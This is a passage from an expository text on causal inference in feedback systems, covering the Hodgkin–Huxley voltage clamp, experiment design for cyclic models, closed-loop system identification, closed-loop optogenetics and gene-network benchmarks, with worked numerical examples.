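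Separating the two paths requires a second intervention. Letting glucagon vary and adjusting for it afterwards with a regression fails here because insulin affects glucagon, so glucagon contains information about V. If V and W have the same variance, a regression of insulin on glucose and glucagon gives a coefficient of 0.48 for glucose and zero for glucagon, even when the doctor sets glucose at random. The glucose coefficient is the same as it would be without the adjustment, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that glucagon has no effect on insulin.

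### The voltage clamp

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held one variable fixed and blocked one of two paths to explain how nerves carry signals. The inside of a resting nerve fibre is about 60 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a change of about 100 mV in this voltage that travels along the fibre and lasts about a millisecond.

The impulse comes from a loop in which the voltage affects how easily ions can cross the membrane (its conductance), and the charge of the ions that cross changes the voltage. Depolarisation, a change that makes the inside less negative, lets sodium ions in. Their positive charge depolarises the membrane further, which lets in more sodium. Depolarisation also lets potassium ions out, but more slowly, and this restores the original voltage. A recording of the voltage during an impulse shows the combined result of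 all these effects.

Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon*, began with a point intervention. They gave a squid nerve fibre an electric shock that was almost over in eight microseconds and left the membrane to respond. At 6°C, a depolarisation of less than 12 mV died away, and a larger one set off a full impulse. Very close to the threshold, the voltage could hover for some time before dying away or setting off an impulse. The shocks showed how the feedback loop behaved from each starting voltage, but not how the conductance depended on the voltage.

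Hodgkin and colleagues needed a clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level. George Marmont had begun to develop one in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the Second World War, according to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*. Hodgkin and colleagues pushed two fine silver wires two or three centimetres down the inside of a fibre about half a millimetre wide. One wire measured the voltage, and an amplifier compared it with the chosen level and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. The measured voltage followed the chosen one with a delay of about a millionth of a second and an accuracy of 1–2%.

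The current through the membrane has two parts:

I = C × (rate of change of voltage) + ionic current,

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. When the voltage is constant, the first part is zero, so the current that the amplifier supplies equals the current that the ions carry. The voltage still affects the conductance, but the ions no longer affect the voltage, because the amplifier removes their charge as fast as it arrives.

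When the experimenters depolarised the membrane by 65 mV and held it there, current first flowed inwards, reaching 0.6 milliamperes per square centimetre, and then outwards, reaching 1.3. A change of the same size in the opposite direction produced an inward current of only about 0.03. Without the amplifier, the early inward current would have changed the voltage at 750 volts per second, roughly as fast as the steepest part of a natural impulse. (The 1952 papers count inward current as positive and depolarisation as negative, the reverse of modern practice. Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, calls this a significant obstacle for students.)

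The clamp was imperfect because tissue around the membrane added a small electrical resistance. The voltage across the membrane itself could therefore differ from the measured voltage, by about 20% in a test at 30 mV. A correcting circuit reduced the error to about 2.5%, but too strong a correction could destroy the fibre, so the team did not use the circuit when a fibre had to last.

#### Separating sodium from potassium

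The clamp gave the total current at each voltage, but voltage affects this total by at least two paths, through sodium and through potassium. In *Currents Carried by Sodium and Potassium Ions Through the Membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) intervened on the sodium path by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, an ion that does not carry the early current. When they repeated the 65 mV depolarisation, a small outward current replaced the inward one as sodium left the fibre. The later outward current fell by only 15–20%. Both changes reversed when they put the sea water back.

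They also tested the sodium explanation quantitatively. At one voltage, the electrical force on sodium ions balances the effect of the concentration difference, and no net sodium current flows. Physical chemistry predicts how far this voltage should shift when the outside sodium concentration changes. With 30% of the usual sodium, the predicted shift was 28.9 mV and the measured one was 30 mV. In three runs with 10%, the predicted shifts were just over 55 mV and the measured ones were 55, 56 and 54 mV. The four runs used only two fibres, but an explanation that didn't involve sodium would give no reason to expect this agreement.

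Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated the two currents separately. Call the sodium current in sea water N, the potassium current K, and the ratio of the sodium current in the low-sodium solution to that in sea water k. The total currents in the two solutions are

I = N + K and I′ = kN + K,

so N = (I − I′)/(1 − k) and K = (I′ − kI)/(1 − k). They measured k at the very start of each record, before the potassium current had begun to change. Suppose that k is −0.2 and that at some moment the total is 0.4 inwards in sea water and 0.2 outwards in the other solution. The sodium current is then 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 inwards, and the potassium current is 0.1 outwards.

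The method assumes that removing sodium leaves the potassium current alone, and that the sodium current changes in size or direction but follows the same course over time. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that only the consistency of the results could justify these assumptions. The calculated potassium currents had a similar shape at every voltage, but the calculated sodium current sometimes changed direction after about 2 milliseconds, which made no sense. They attributed this to errors in the voltage control and treated their later sodium values as unreliable.

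Choline also raised the resting voltage by about 4 mV, so Hodgkin and Huxley compared records at the same final voltage instead of the same change in voltage. Because fibres deteriorated during an experiment, Hodgkin and Huxley tested the first solution again at the end and averaged the two sets of records. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the method assumed there were only two currents, which turned out to be essentially correct for this fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that their potassium figures included a small constant current from other ions.

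#### Measured conductances

Each ion's conductance is its current divided by its driving force, which is the difference between the membrane voltage and the voltage at which that ion's current is zero. In fresh fibres, the sodium and potassium conductances each reached about 30–35 thousandths of a mho per square centimetre. At that conductance, one square centimetre of membrane has a resistance of about 30 ohms, compared with about 1,000 at rest. For small depolarisations, every extra 4 mV multiplied the peak sodium conductance by about 2.7, and every extra 5 mV did the same for potassium. An extra 10 mV therefore raises the sodium conductance about twelvefold, which explains why the impulse rises so abruptly.

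Holding the voltage fixed also showed whether the conductance responds to the voltage or to the current, which change together in a free membrane. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), Hodgkin and Huxley noted that lowering the outside sodium far enough reverses the sodium current at a fixed voltage without changing its time course. The conductance therefore responds to the voltage.

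A clamp can mislead if clamping changes the relationship it is meant to measure. Hodgkin and Huxley checked for this by putting the conductances they had measured under the clamp into equations that let the voltage vary, which restored the feedback. The impulse they calculated had a realistic shape and speed.

Clamping a whole group of neurons is harder. *Towards Optogenetic Feedback Control of Neural Population Dynamics* (Johnsen, 2023) proposes stimulating genetically modified cells with light while electrodes record them, with a controller that keeps their firing rate at a target. Holding the group at its usual rate would stop it from passing on a signal while the rest of the network still received ordinary input. Destroying or silencing the group would also stop the signal, but could put the network into a state it never normally enters. Earlier experimenters had used this kind of control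 to hold the firing rate of a single cell in an awake mouse, but in 2023 Johnsen knew of nobody who had used it to answer a complex question about how brain systems work.

### How many experiments a loop needs

Two clamps were enough to separate the direct effect of glucose on insulin from the path through glucagon. To find every direct effect in a linear loop, a researcher needs experiments that meet the pair condition, which means that for every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment sets the first and leaves the second free. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, also require the equations to have a unique solution in every experiment.

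With glucose, insulin and glucagon there are six ordered pairs. Three experiments, each holding one variable at 1, cover them all:

| Variable held at 1 | Change in glucose | Change in insulin | Change in glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 | 0.48 | −0.64 |
| Insulin | −0.65 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Glucagon | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |

Suppose the researcher does not know the equations. Let p be the direct effect of glucose on insulin and q the direct effect of glucagon on insulin. When glucose is at 1, insulin receives p directly and −0.64q through glucagon. When glucagon is at 1, insulin receives q directly and 0.25p through glucose. This gives

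p − 0.64q = 0.48

q + 0.25p = 0.70,

and the solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. Other pairs of experiments give the direct effects on glucose and on glucagon in the same way.

If the researcher leaves out the glucagon experiment, only the first equation remains. One model that fits has no effect of glucagon on insulin, a direct effect of glucose of 0.48, and a hidden common cause of insulin and glucagon. It reproduces the passive records and both remaining experiments exactly, but it predicts that holding glucagon at 1 would raise insulin by 0.23, when the true figure is 0.70. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that whenever a set of experiments misses a pair, there are two models that those experiments cannot distinguish. A particular loop may still need fewer experiments, but nobody can count on that in advance.

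A researcher needs fewer experiments if each one holds several variables at once. The pair condition requires that, for any two variables, some experiment hold the first and leave the second free, and another do the reverse, so the set of experiments that hold one variable cannot be contained in the set that hold another. With four experiments, six variables can each be held in a different pair of experiments (1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on), and each experiment then holds three variables. Five experiments are enough for ten variables, and ten experiments for 252.

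Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2025), in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models*, need fewer experiments because they assume more, namely that there are no hidden common causes and that at most one noise term is Gaussian. Passive records then determine the equations, but not which variable each equation sets. In the two-variable loop, the effect of X on Y could therefore be 0.8 or −2, the same two candidates left by the records of rainfall and income.

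Clamping X breaks the equation that determined X, so the equation that still holds must be the one for Y. In general, each way of matching the equations to the variables gives a different candidate model. The three hormones have six candidates because every variable appears in every equation. Clamping one hormone identifies its equation and leaves two candidates, and clamping a second leaves one. If the variables form a simple ring, in which each affects only the next, there are two candidates however long the ring is, and one clamp is enough to tell which is right.

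Sharifian and colleagues choose each clamp after seeing the results of the last, picking the variable whose clamping should rule out the most candidates on average. Large loops have too many candidates to list, so they estimate these averages from random samples. They prove that this step-by-step choice comes close to the best possible plan. In their simulations, the number of clamps was close to the theoretical minimum, the smallest number of variables whose removal would leave no loop. An experimenter can also tell from passive records which variables share a loop, and needs no clamps for the rest.

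An experimenter should choose between the two plans based on how plausible a hidden common cause is. For example, adrenaline released under stress affects glucose, insulin and glucagon, so a physiologist who cannot measure it would do better to meet the pair condition.

### Clamps that remove the equilibrium

These plans assume that the system settles to a single state while the experimenter holds some of its variables fixed. A loop that settles on its own may not settle when one variable is held fixed, because that variable may have been stabilizing the others.

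Suppose the number of prey in a reserve would grow by 10% a month without predators, and each predator lowers this rate by one percentage point. If wardens do not intervene, the two populations can balance with ten predators. If they hold the number of predators at nine, the prey grow by 1% a month for as long as the food lasts. If they hold it at eleven, the prey decline towards zero. If they hold it at exactly ten, any number of prey is an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on how many there were when the intervention began. The intervention do(predators=9) is clearly defined, but the equations have no equilibrium with living prey under it.

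*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) describes a digital thermostat that an engineer has made too sensitive, so its valve swings back and forth from one reading to the next. The equilibrium has not moved, so a model of the equilibrium alone cannot reveal the problem. Other loops have two equilibria for the same inputs, and their history determines which one they occupy. A clamp may then give different results in two otherwise identical systems, and a brief nudge can permanently move a system from one equilibrium to the other.

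In 2021 Stephan Bongers and colleagues gave a rigorous treatment of causal models with loops and defined a class of "simple" models, whose equations have a unique solution for every subset of the variables, given the others. Saha and colleagues show that a model is simple if one round of updating always brings any two possible states of the system closer together by some fixed proportion. A model that meets this condition stays simple after any shift, and after any scale intervention that multiplies by a factor between −1 and 1.

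The two-variable model of glucose and insulin meets the condition because each round shrinks the larger of the two differences to at most 0.8 of its size. An intervention that tripled the right-hand side of the glucose equation would change a to −1.5 and ab to −1.2, so a loop that adjusts step by step would swing more and more widely. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the heater model can settle without meeting it.

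### Settling first or intervening first

Denver Dash showed in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005) that an equilibrium model can give the wrong answer even when the clamped system settles. The result can depend on whether an analyst lets the system settle and then applies do() to its equilibrium equations, or applies do() to the moving system and then lets it settle.

Consider a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Ten litres a minute flow in, and the drain lets out half a litre a minute for every centimetre of water. The water rises until the outflow equals the inflow, at a depth of 20 centimetres. An analyst who sees only settled baths might write two equations:

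outflow = inflow

depth = outflow/0.5

Both equations are true of every settled bath. The first seems to set the outflow and the second the depth. If somebody adds extra water to hold the depth at 30 centimetres, the operation do(depth=30) replaces the second equation, and the first still gives an outflow of 10 litres a minute. But in a real bath, the deeper water drains at 15 litres a minute.

The analyst assigned the equations to the wrong variables. While the water is still rising, the depth determines the outflow, and the difference between inflow and outflow determines how fast the depth changes. "Outflow = inflow" is the condition for the depth to stop changing, so it should be assigned to the depth, even though the depth does not appear in it. With that assignment, do(depth=30) removes that equation and leaves the drain equation, which gives an outflow of 15. In 2013, Joris Mooij,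 Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf used this kind of assignment to derive equilibrium causal models from equations of motion. Intervening on the equilibrium model then gives the same result as intervening on the equations of motion and letting the system settle, provided that the system still settles after the intervention.

The difficulty does not arise for X = aY + U and Y = bX + V if each variable moves towards the value that its own equation gives. An investigator who only has data recorded after the system settled may not know whether this is true. To find out, they need to observe the system while it is changing, or at least know from physics or physiology which variable each equation drives.

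### The dispute over simultaneous equations

Heckman and Pinto's complaint about simultaneous causes concerns the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for turning expressions with do() into probabilities that can be estimated from observational data. They also object that the rules use only the independences that a graph implies, whereas economists often identify an effect by assuming something about the form of an equation, such as linearity.

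Their alternative, which they trace to Haavelmo, adds a hypothetical copy of X to the model. The copy replaces X in the equation for Y, and the investigator varies the copy while X keeps its own equation. In the two-variable loop, Y = 0.8 × (copy) + V, so setting the copy to 1 raises Y by 0.8 on average, as does the clamp do(X=1). The methods differ only in their treatment of X, which stays at 1 under the clamp but averages −0.4 in the hypothetical model because it still responds to Y.

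Researchers have answered the first objection by extending Pearl's rules, which he had proved only for graphs without loops. In 2019 Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij proved versions of all three rules for models with loops and hidden common causes, using the cautious rule for reading independences from a graph.

The extended rules still allow few conclusions about variables on the same loop. To replace do(X) with an observation of X, a researcher must show that X and Y would be independent if the arrows out of X were removed. In a loop, the path from Y to X remains, so X and Y are still dependent. This restriction is correct because models with different effects of X on Y can fit the same observational data.

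Heckman and Pinto's second objection is stronger. Rainfall identifies the demand curve if it affects sales only through the price and the demand equation is linear. The effect of price is then the covariance of rainfall with quantity divided by the covariance of rainfall with price. The rules cannot derive this result because the graph does not show whether an equation is linear.

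## Experimenting while the loop keeps running

A clamp opens the loop, which is often unsafe or impractical. An aircraft that is unstable without its autopilot would crash if engineers tested it with the autopilot off. Doctors can't suspend a patient's hormones, and ministers can't suspend a country's prices. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the most common reason for keeping the loop closed is probably that factories, heating systems and water supplies depend on their controllers, so operators collect data with the controllers running.

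Engineers leave the controller on, add a small outside signal, and record how both variables respond. An outside signal is variation that enters the loop at a known point and is independent of the system's own noise.

### The outside-signal ratio

In the earlier heater model, u is the heat, y is the temperature and v is the weather:

y = 2u + v

u = −4y + r

The term r is an outside signal if, for example, somebody tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to turn the thermostat's dial up or down. The slope of temperature on heat still depends on how much the dial moves. The experimenter can avoid that slope by comparing r with each variable separately. From the heater's equation,

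Cov(r, y) = Cov(r, 2u + v) = 2 Cov(r, u) + Cov(r, v).

The coin knows nothing of the weather, so Cov(r, v) is zero, and dividing by Cov(r, u) gives

Cov(r, y)/Cov(r, u) = 2.

If r has variance R, the two covariances are 2R/9 and R/9, so their ratio is 2 for any R above zero, including R = 2, where heat and temperature are uncorrelated.

The derivation doesn't use the thermostat's equation, so the ratio would still give the heater's effect if the thermostat were faulty or responded differently at night, as long as moving the dial changes the heat. To measure the thermostat's own response, the experimenter needs a random signal that affects the temperature directly, such as a lamp that warms the room and is switched on by a coin toss. The lamp's covariance with the heat, divided by its covariance with the temperature, gives the thermostat's response, −4.

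In a finite set of records, the coin and the weather will be slightly correlated by chance. Let S be the average of r × v in the sample divided by the average of r². The estimated ratio is then

2 + 9S/(1 − 4S).

S is typically about 1/√(NR) in size, where N is the number of independent readings. The table shows results for 10,000 readings when the weather has variance 1.

| Size of each dial move, relative to the weather's standard deviation | R | Range containing the middle 95% of estimates |
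|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.84 to 2.19 |
| 32% | 0.1 | 1.55 to 2.74 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.0 to 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | −8.9 to 8.5 |

A weak signal also biases the estimate. As S grows, 9S/(1 − 4S) approaches −2.25 and the ratio approaches −0.25, the slope in the passive records. In the bottom row, half of the estimates are below 0.12.

The thermostat makes the problem worse because it lets only a ninth of each dial movement through to the heat. With a reasonably strong signal, the experimenter needs 81 times as many readings as with the thermostat disconnected. Stronger signals help but make the room less comfortable, so much of the engineering work on such experiments aims to reach the required accuracy with the least disturbance.

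### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Real heaters take time to warm a room, so engineers estimate how a whole series of past inputs affects the output. They call the part of the loop they want to learn about the plant. Here is a version of the heater with an hour's delay and a gentler thermostat:

y_t = 2u_{t−1} + v_t

u_t = −0.4y_t + r_t

v_t = 0.5v_{t−1} + e_t

Half of each hour's weather carries over to the next hour, and e_t is the unpredictable part, with variance 1.

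#### The direct method

An analyst using the direct method ignores the loop. They record u and y, choose a model that predicts y from past values of both, and pick the coefficients that minimize the prediction errors. They do not need to know the controller or record r.

The delay is what makes this work. This hour's temperature depends on last hour's heat, which the thermostat set before e_t happened, so the new error is independent of every predictor. The analyst must also describe the noise correctly. If r has variance 0.1 and the analyst simply regresses temperature on the previous hour's heat, the slope is 1.64. Persistent weather affected last hour's temperature, hence last hour's heat, and it is still affecting the temperature now. Substituting the weather's equation into the heater's gives the right regression:

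y_t = 2u_{t−1} + 0.5y_{t−1} − u_{t−2} + e_t.

Students at Linköping University see the same failure in 10,000 measurements from a simulated loop. A model with the right equation for the plant but no noise model is very different from the true system. Adding a noise model of the right form brings it very close. Spectral analysis, which estimates the response at each frequency without assuming an equation, produces a false peak with a narrow error band. Because the band is narrow, an engineer who didn't know the true system could easily believe the peak.

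#### The indirect method

The indirect method uses measurements of the signal and the output but not of the heat. The analyst measures how the output responds to the signal with the loop closed, then uses the known controller to calculate how the plant itself responds to heat.

In the heater without a delay, turning the dial up by one unit raises the temperature by 2/9 of a unit. If the heater's effect is b and the thermostat cuts the heat by 4 units per unit of warming, the closed-loop response is b/(1 + 4b). Setting this equal to 2/9 gives b = 2. This calculation needs no noise model because the signal is independent of the noise, whatever form the noise takes.

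The method's weakness is that the analyst must know the controller very accurately. Suppose the thermostat cuts the heat by 3.9 units, not 4. The measured response is then 2/8.8, and an analyst who still assumes 4 calculates b = 2.5. A 2.5% error in the controller's setting has caused a 25% error in the estimated effect of the heater. If the true figure is 3.5, the calculation divides by zero. The stronger the feedback, the less the closed-loop response depends on the plant, and the more the estimate depends on the controller's specification. Real controllers also depart from their specifications, for example when a furnace reaches full power.

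An analyst who can also record the heat does not need the specification. In the two-stage method, the analyst fits a model from the signal r to the heat u, uses it to calculate the part of the heat that comes from the signal, and then fits a model from that part to the temperature. Without a delay, this is the outside-signal ratio in two steps. The method gave accurate models in Linköping University's exercise.

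#### The joint input-output method

Sometimes there is no recorded signal and no known controller, as when a human operator adjusts a valve by judgement. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) covers this case. The analyst models u and y together as driven by two streams of unpredictable noise, one entering at the plant and one at the operator, and then calculates the plant from that model.

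In the delayed heater, suppose that r_t is now the operator's unrecorded whim. The part of the temperature that cannot be predicted from the past is e_t, because this hour's heat has not yet had an effect. The unpredictable part of the heat is −0.4e_t + r_t. Regressing that on e_t gives the operator's usual response, −0.4, and leaves r_t as the residual. The analyst can then see that a one-unit whim raises the heat by one unit at once and the temperature by two units an hour later, and can take the same ratio as before, using the recovered r_t as the outside signal.

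The joint method fails if the operator's actions depend entirely on feedback, because no independent variation is left. It also fails if the operator follows a linear rule that changes over time. The direct method can handle a changing rule, but it requires the analyst to choose the model's form in advance, which the joint method does not.

If the operator looks out of the window and adjusts the valve for the current weather, the noise is correlated, and the analyst can no longer separate that response from the response to the temperature. Anderson and Gevers showed that the plant can still be recoverable even though the operator's rule is not. An operator who reads the weather forecast causes a worse problem, because extra heat would tend to come before cold hours and the records would understate what the heater does.

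### Loops that need no added signal

Both the direct and the joint methods assume a delay somewhere in the loop. If heat and temperature affected each other instantly, the ambiguity of the two-equation market would return.

A delay is enough by itself to identify the causal effect when the noise can't be predicted from the past. If that were true of v_t in the delayed heater, regressing temperature on the previous hour's heat would give 2 even if nobody ever touched the dial, because the weather would supply the necessary variation in heat.

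Now suppose that the room holds some of its warmth and that the dial never moves:

y_t = 0.5y_{t−1} + 2u_{t−1} + e_t

u_t = −0.4y_t

Substituting the thermostat's equation gives y_t = −0.3y_{t−1} + e_t. From the records we can estimate only the coefficient −0.3, which could equally come from a room that keeps half its warmth and a heater with effect 2, a room that keeps 90% of its warmth and a heater with effect 3, or a heater with no effect at all. No regression can tell these cases apart, because the heat is always an exact multiple of the temperature.

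A more complicated thermostat solves this. If it also responds to the previous hour's temperature, with u_t = −0.4y_t − 0.1y_{t−1}, the records follow

y_t = −0.3y_{t−1} − 0.2y_{t−2} + e_t.

The heater's effect is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the room's memory is −0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5. Changing the thermostat's setting also works. If it were −0.2 instead of −0.4, the coefficient on last hour's temperature would be 0.1, and the two settings would give two equations for the two unknowns, the heater's effect and the room's memory.

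Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, worked out exactly how much complexity is enough and how much outside signal makes up for a shortfall. They measure a signal's richness by the number of frequencies in it. A constant has order 1 and a sine wave order 2, and each further sine wave adds 2. Suppose that the output depends on its own last n_a values and on the last n_b inputs, while the controller looks back n_x steps at the output and n_y steps at its own past actions. Records without any added signal determine the model if and only if

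n_x ≥ n_a or n_y ≥ n_b.

If neither holds, almost any signal works as long as its order is at least the smaller of n_a − n_x and n_b − n_y. For the room above, n_a and n_b are both 1 and the simple thermostat has no memory, so a signal of order 1 is enough. If the noise has memory separate from the plant's, the required order rises by the length of that memory.

One test of the result used a simulated plant with four unknown coefficients and 100,000 readings. When the controller used the output from one step back, no added signal was needed. With a simpler controller, the data were inadequate until a constant signal was added. When a model with six coefficients was fitted to the same plant, the constant signal left one combination of coefficients undetermined, but a sine wave resolved it. The richness of the signal needed therefore depends on the model being fitted, so anyone who is unsure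 about the plant and chooses a larger model should also choose a richer signal. A constant signal also works only if the noise averages zero. If the weather warmed up just as somebody turned up the heater, the analyst would wrongly attribute the warmth to the heater.

In a system with several inputs, engineers must choose where to apply the signal. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, showed that they don't have to disturb every input, contrary to a widespread assumption. If the controller is complex enough, the noise alone is enough to identify the system, but disturbing one or several inputs gives the same accuracy in less time.

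Repeating an uninformative experiment does not help. *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (Mussabayeva, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from EEG, which records brain activity through the scalp. If an experimenter stimulates only one source, and that source never passes activity to a second one, no number of repetitions can show how the second source affects the rest.

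One remedy is to change how one source responds to the others for a single time step, which can push activity where ordinary stimulation doesn't. In simulations with twelve sources, ordinary stimulation reached only four. Eight such changes were enough to recover every connection in all 32 systems, even though the analyst did not know in advance which source each change had affected. Methods that used only the ordinary responses failed every time. The simulations assumed linear dynamics and an accurate model of how each source appears at the sensors, and neither assumption is certain to hold in a real head.

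### Randomising within a responsive system

Biology and medicine have a method similar to the engineers' signal, in which an experimenter tosses a coin to decide each treatment. In optogenetics, researchers genetically modify neurons so that light switches them on or off. An open-loop experiment delivers the light at random, whatever the animal is doing. In a closed-loop experiment, the animal's behaviour or recorded brain activity determines when light is possible, and a coin toss decides whether it is delivered. For example, a mouse might receive light half the times it approaches a lever, and never otherwise.

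Levis, Loewinger and Pereira argue in *Causal Inference in the Closed-Loop* (NeurIPS 2024) that standard analyses of such experiments can hide real effects. The usual analysis compares average behaviour between animals with the light-sensitive protein and control animals without it. *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics* (Loewinger, Levis and Pereira, 2024), a longer version of the work, contains an artificial example in which this comparison shows no difference.

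In the example, an animal approaches the lever on 70% of trials, and light follows 80% of approaches. In animals with the protein, light on one trial cuts the chance of an approach on the next trial to 20%. The outcome on each trial is one point for an approach on that trial, one for an approach on the previous trial, and half a point for light on each of those two trials, plus noise. Control animals average 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Animals with the protein approach on only half of the trials and receive light on 40%, so they average 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2, which is also 1.4. Light raises the outcome directly but also reduces approaches, and the two effects cancel.

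Comparing trials with and without light in the same animals is no better. Light does nothing in the control group, yet scores there are 0.68 points higher on trials with light, because light comes only when the animal has approached. Adjusting for the approach corrects the estimate for light on the current trial but biases the estimate for light on the previous trial. The adjusted estimate for the earlier light is half a point. If no further light follows, the earlier light's total effect is zero, because it also reduces approaches by 0.5 on average, which cancels the gain. The approach is both a result of the last treatment and a cause of the next, so an analysis goes wrong whether it ignores the approach or holds it fixed.

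Loewinger and colleagues compare rules for the last few trials instead. One rule might be "no light on the previous trial, then light now if the animal approaches", and another "no light on either trial". They find the stretches of the records that match each rule and weight each stretch by the inverse of its probability under the coin tosses. If light follows 75% of opportunities, an animal with two opportunities had a 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% chance of receiving light only on the first, so its stretch counts 5.3 times. The weighted average for each rule estimates what would have happened if every animal had followed it. In the artificial example, comparing the two rules gives 0.35 for animals with the protein, which is the light's half-point effect multiplied by the 70% chance of an approach, and zero for control animals.

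The method estimates the effect of an opportunity for light, not of light on every trial, because the records contain no trials in which light came without an approach. It needs no assumption about how the animal's behaviour depends on its past. However, the researcher has to know the probability of light on each trial, and some opportunities must pass without light.

Loewinger and colleagues reanalysed a 2023 experiment in which Markowitz and colleagues used light to trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, when a mouse adopted a chosen pose. The experiment tested whether this taught the mouse to adopt the pose more often. Markowitz and colleagues found an increase when they pooled all six poses, but a standard comparison of the groups showed no significant effect for any single pose. The new analysis found that, for five of the six, an opportunity for light reduced the chance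 of repeating the pose soon afterwards, relative to control animals. There were also signs of a slower increase. Among the animals with the light-sensitive protein, more opportunities in the last five trials raised the chance of the pose, significantly so for four of the six.

A quick decrease and a slow increase could easily cancel out in a session's total. But control animals also responded to the light, perhaps because it warms the brain, and the two groups have different histories after the first flash. Loewinger and colleagues therefore urge caution when comparing groups in closed-loop experiments, including their own. They recommend open-loop designs unless the question requires a closed loop.

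### Checking the intervention

Like any nudge, an outside signal must affect the outcome only through the intended variable. When feedback is strong, even a small direct effect, or leak, can cause a large error. Suppose each unit on the heater's dial also warms the room directly by 0.05 units, perhaps because the dial controls a fan as well. The ratio becomes 2 + (9 × 0.05)/(1 − 4 × 0.05) = 2.56, so a leak of 0.05 raises the estimate by 0.56. This is the formula for sampling error with the leak in place of S, but taking more readings shrinks S without reducing the leak.

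An experimenter can test whether an intervention leaks beyond its target by repeating it where it should have no effect. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected a silencing drug into Nif, a small area that feeds the song circuit of zebra finches. The birds' songs became variable and unstructured, like the first attempts of young birds. The drug might have spread to HVC, the next area in the circuit, which is thought to generate the song's timing. But the same dose injected outside Nif and closer to HVC left the song intact, so spread to HVC did not explain the change.

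An intervention that directly affects only its target can still change how the rest of the system works. Birds sang normally two days after a brain area called Nif was permanently destroyed. In rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, briefly silencing or stimulating the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats with the area destroyed performed it normally when tested five to ten days later. Otchy and colleagues concluded that these areas are not necessary for the skills, and that suddenly removing the input they provide disrupts other circuits that are necessary.

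They tested this by recording from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's spontaneous activity collapsed and then recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. In a computer model, letting each HVC neuron adjust its own excitability was enough to reproduce the recovery. Earlier studies had missed the disruption because birds do not sing for a day or so after surgery.

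An animal may recover after a brain area is silenced even if it normally relies on that area. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* reports that animals failed at a visual task when light silenced the primary visual cortex on some trials in each session. When the area was silenced for whole sessions, they recovered within one or two days. But when the researchers returned to occasional silencing, the animals failed again on the silenced trials. The researchers interpret this to mean that the area normally guides the task and that the brain can switch to another route when it has to. Lesions alone would have suggested that the area was unnecessary.

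Compensation can also happen quickly. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) found that silencing motion-sensitive neurons biased monkeys' decisions, and that the bias weakened over tens of minutes within each session. An experimenter who averaged over the session would have underestimated the initial effect. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn that such experiments are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. A brief silencing and a lasting lesion are different interventions, much like a point intervention and a sustained one, and a difference between their results is evidence that the system adjusted in the meantime.

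The experimenter should also confirm that the loop stayed stable and kept to the same equations. In the delayed heater, each disturbance returns an hour later at −0.8 times its size. Strengthening the thermostat's response from −0.4 to −0.5, perhaps to compare two settings, would make this factor −1, and the temperature would swing back and forth without settling. Even in a stable loop, a large push can change the equations, because a furnace at full power no longer responds to the dial. Pushing in both directions and at two sizes can check for this. If the responses are not proportional to the pushes, a linear model does not describe the loop at those sizes.

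How long to observe also depends on the loop. Suppose somebody turns the delayed heater's dial up by one unit and leaves it there. The temperature is 2 above its starting point after one hour and 0.4 above it after two, then 1.68 and 0.66, and it eventually settles at 1.11. A reading after one hour happens to give the one-way effect, because the feedback has not yet acted. Only a long record gives the closed-loop response, and a reading after two hours gives neither. Plotting the response over time until it stops changing is safer than choosing one moment in advance.

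### Gene networks and the use of intervention data

Good intervention data help only if the method of analysis takes advantage of them. Biologists can now silence genes one at a time in large numbers of cells and measure the activity of the other genes in each cell. *CausalBench* (2022) used more than 400,000 measurements of cells with a silenced gene to compare methods that infer which genes affect which. Nobody has a complete map of the true network, so the benchmark scores a method partly by whether silencing a gene shifts the activity of the genes the method links to it.

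Methods that used the interventions did no better than those that used only observations, and methods from causal theory did no better than others. Results on synthetic data had looked different. Giving the intervention-based methods a larger share of the interventions brought little or no improvement.

In a 2023 competition on the same benchmark, four entries (Betterboost, Guanlab, MeanDifference and SparseRC) improved steadily as they received data on more interventions (*The CausalBench challenge*, 2023). The earlier methods had failed to extract information that was already in the data.

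Several things could explain why methods that did well on synthetic networks lost their advantage on real cells. Some of the earlier methods, including GIES and DCDI, look for a network without loops, although genes commonly regulate each other in both directions. Silencing is a crude intervention that usually lowers a gene's activity without holding it at a chosen value, so the gene's other regulators still partly affect it. Simulated data also tend to share the assumptions of the methods under test, which would favor those methods on synthetic networks.

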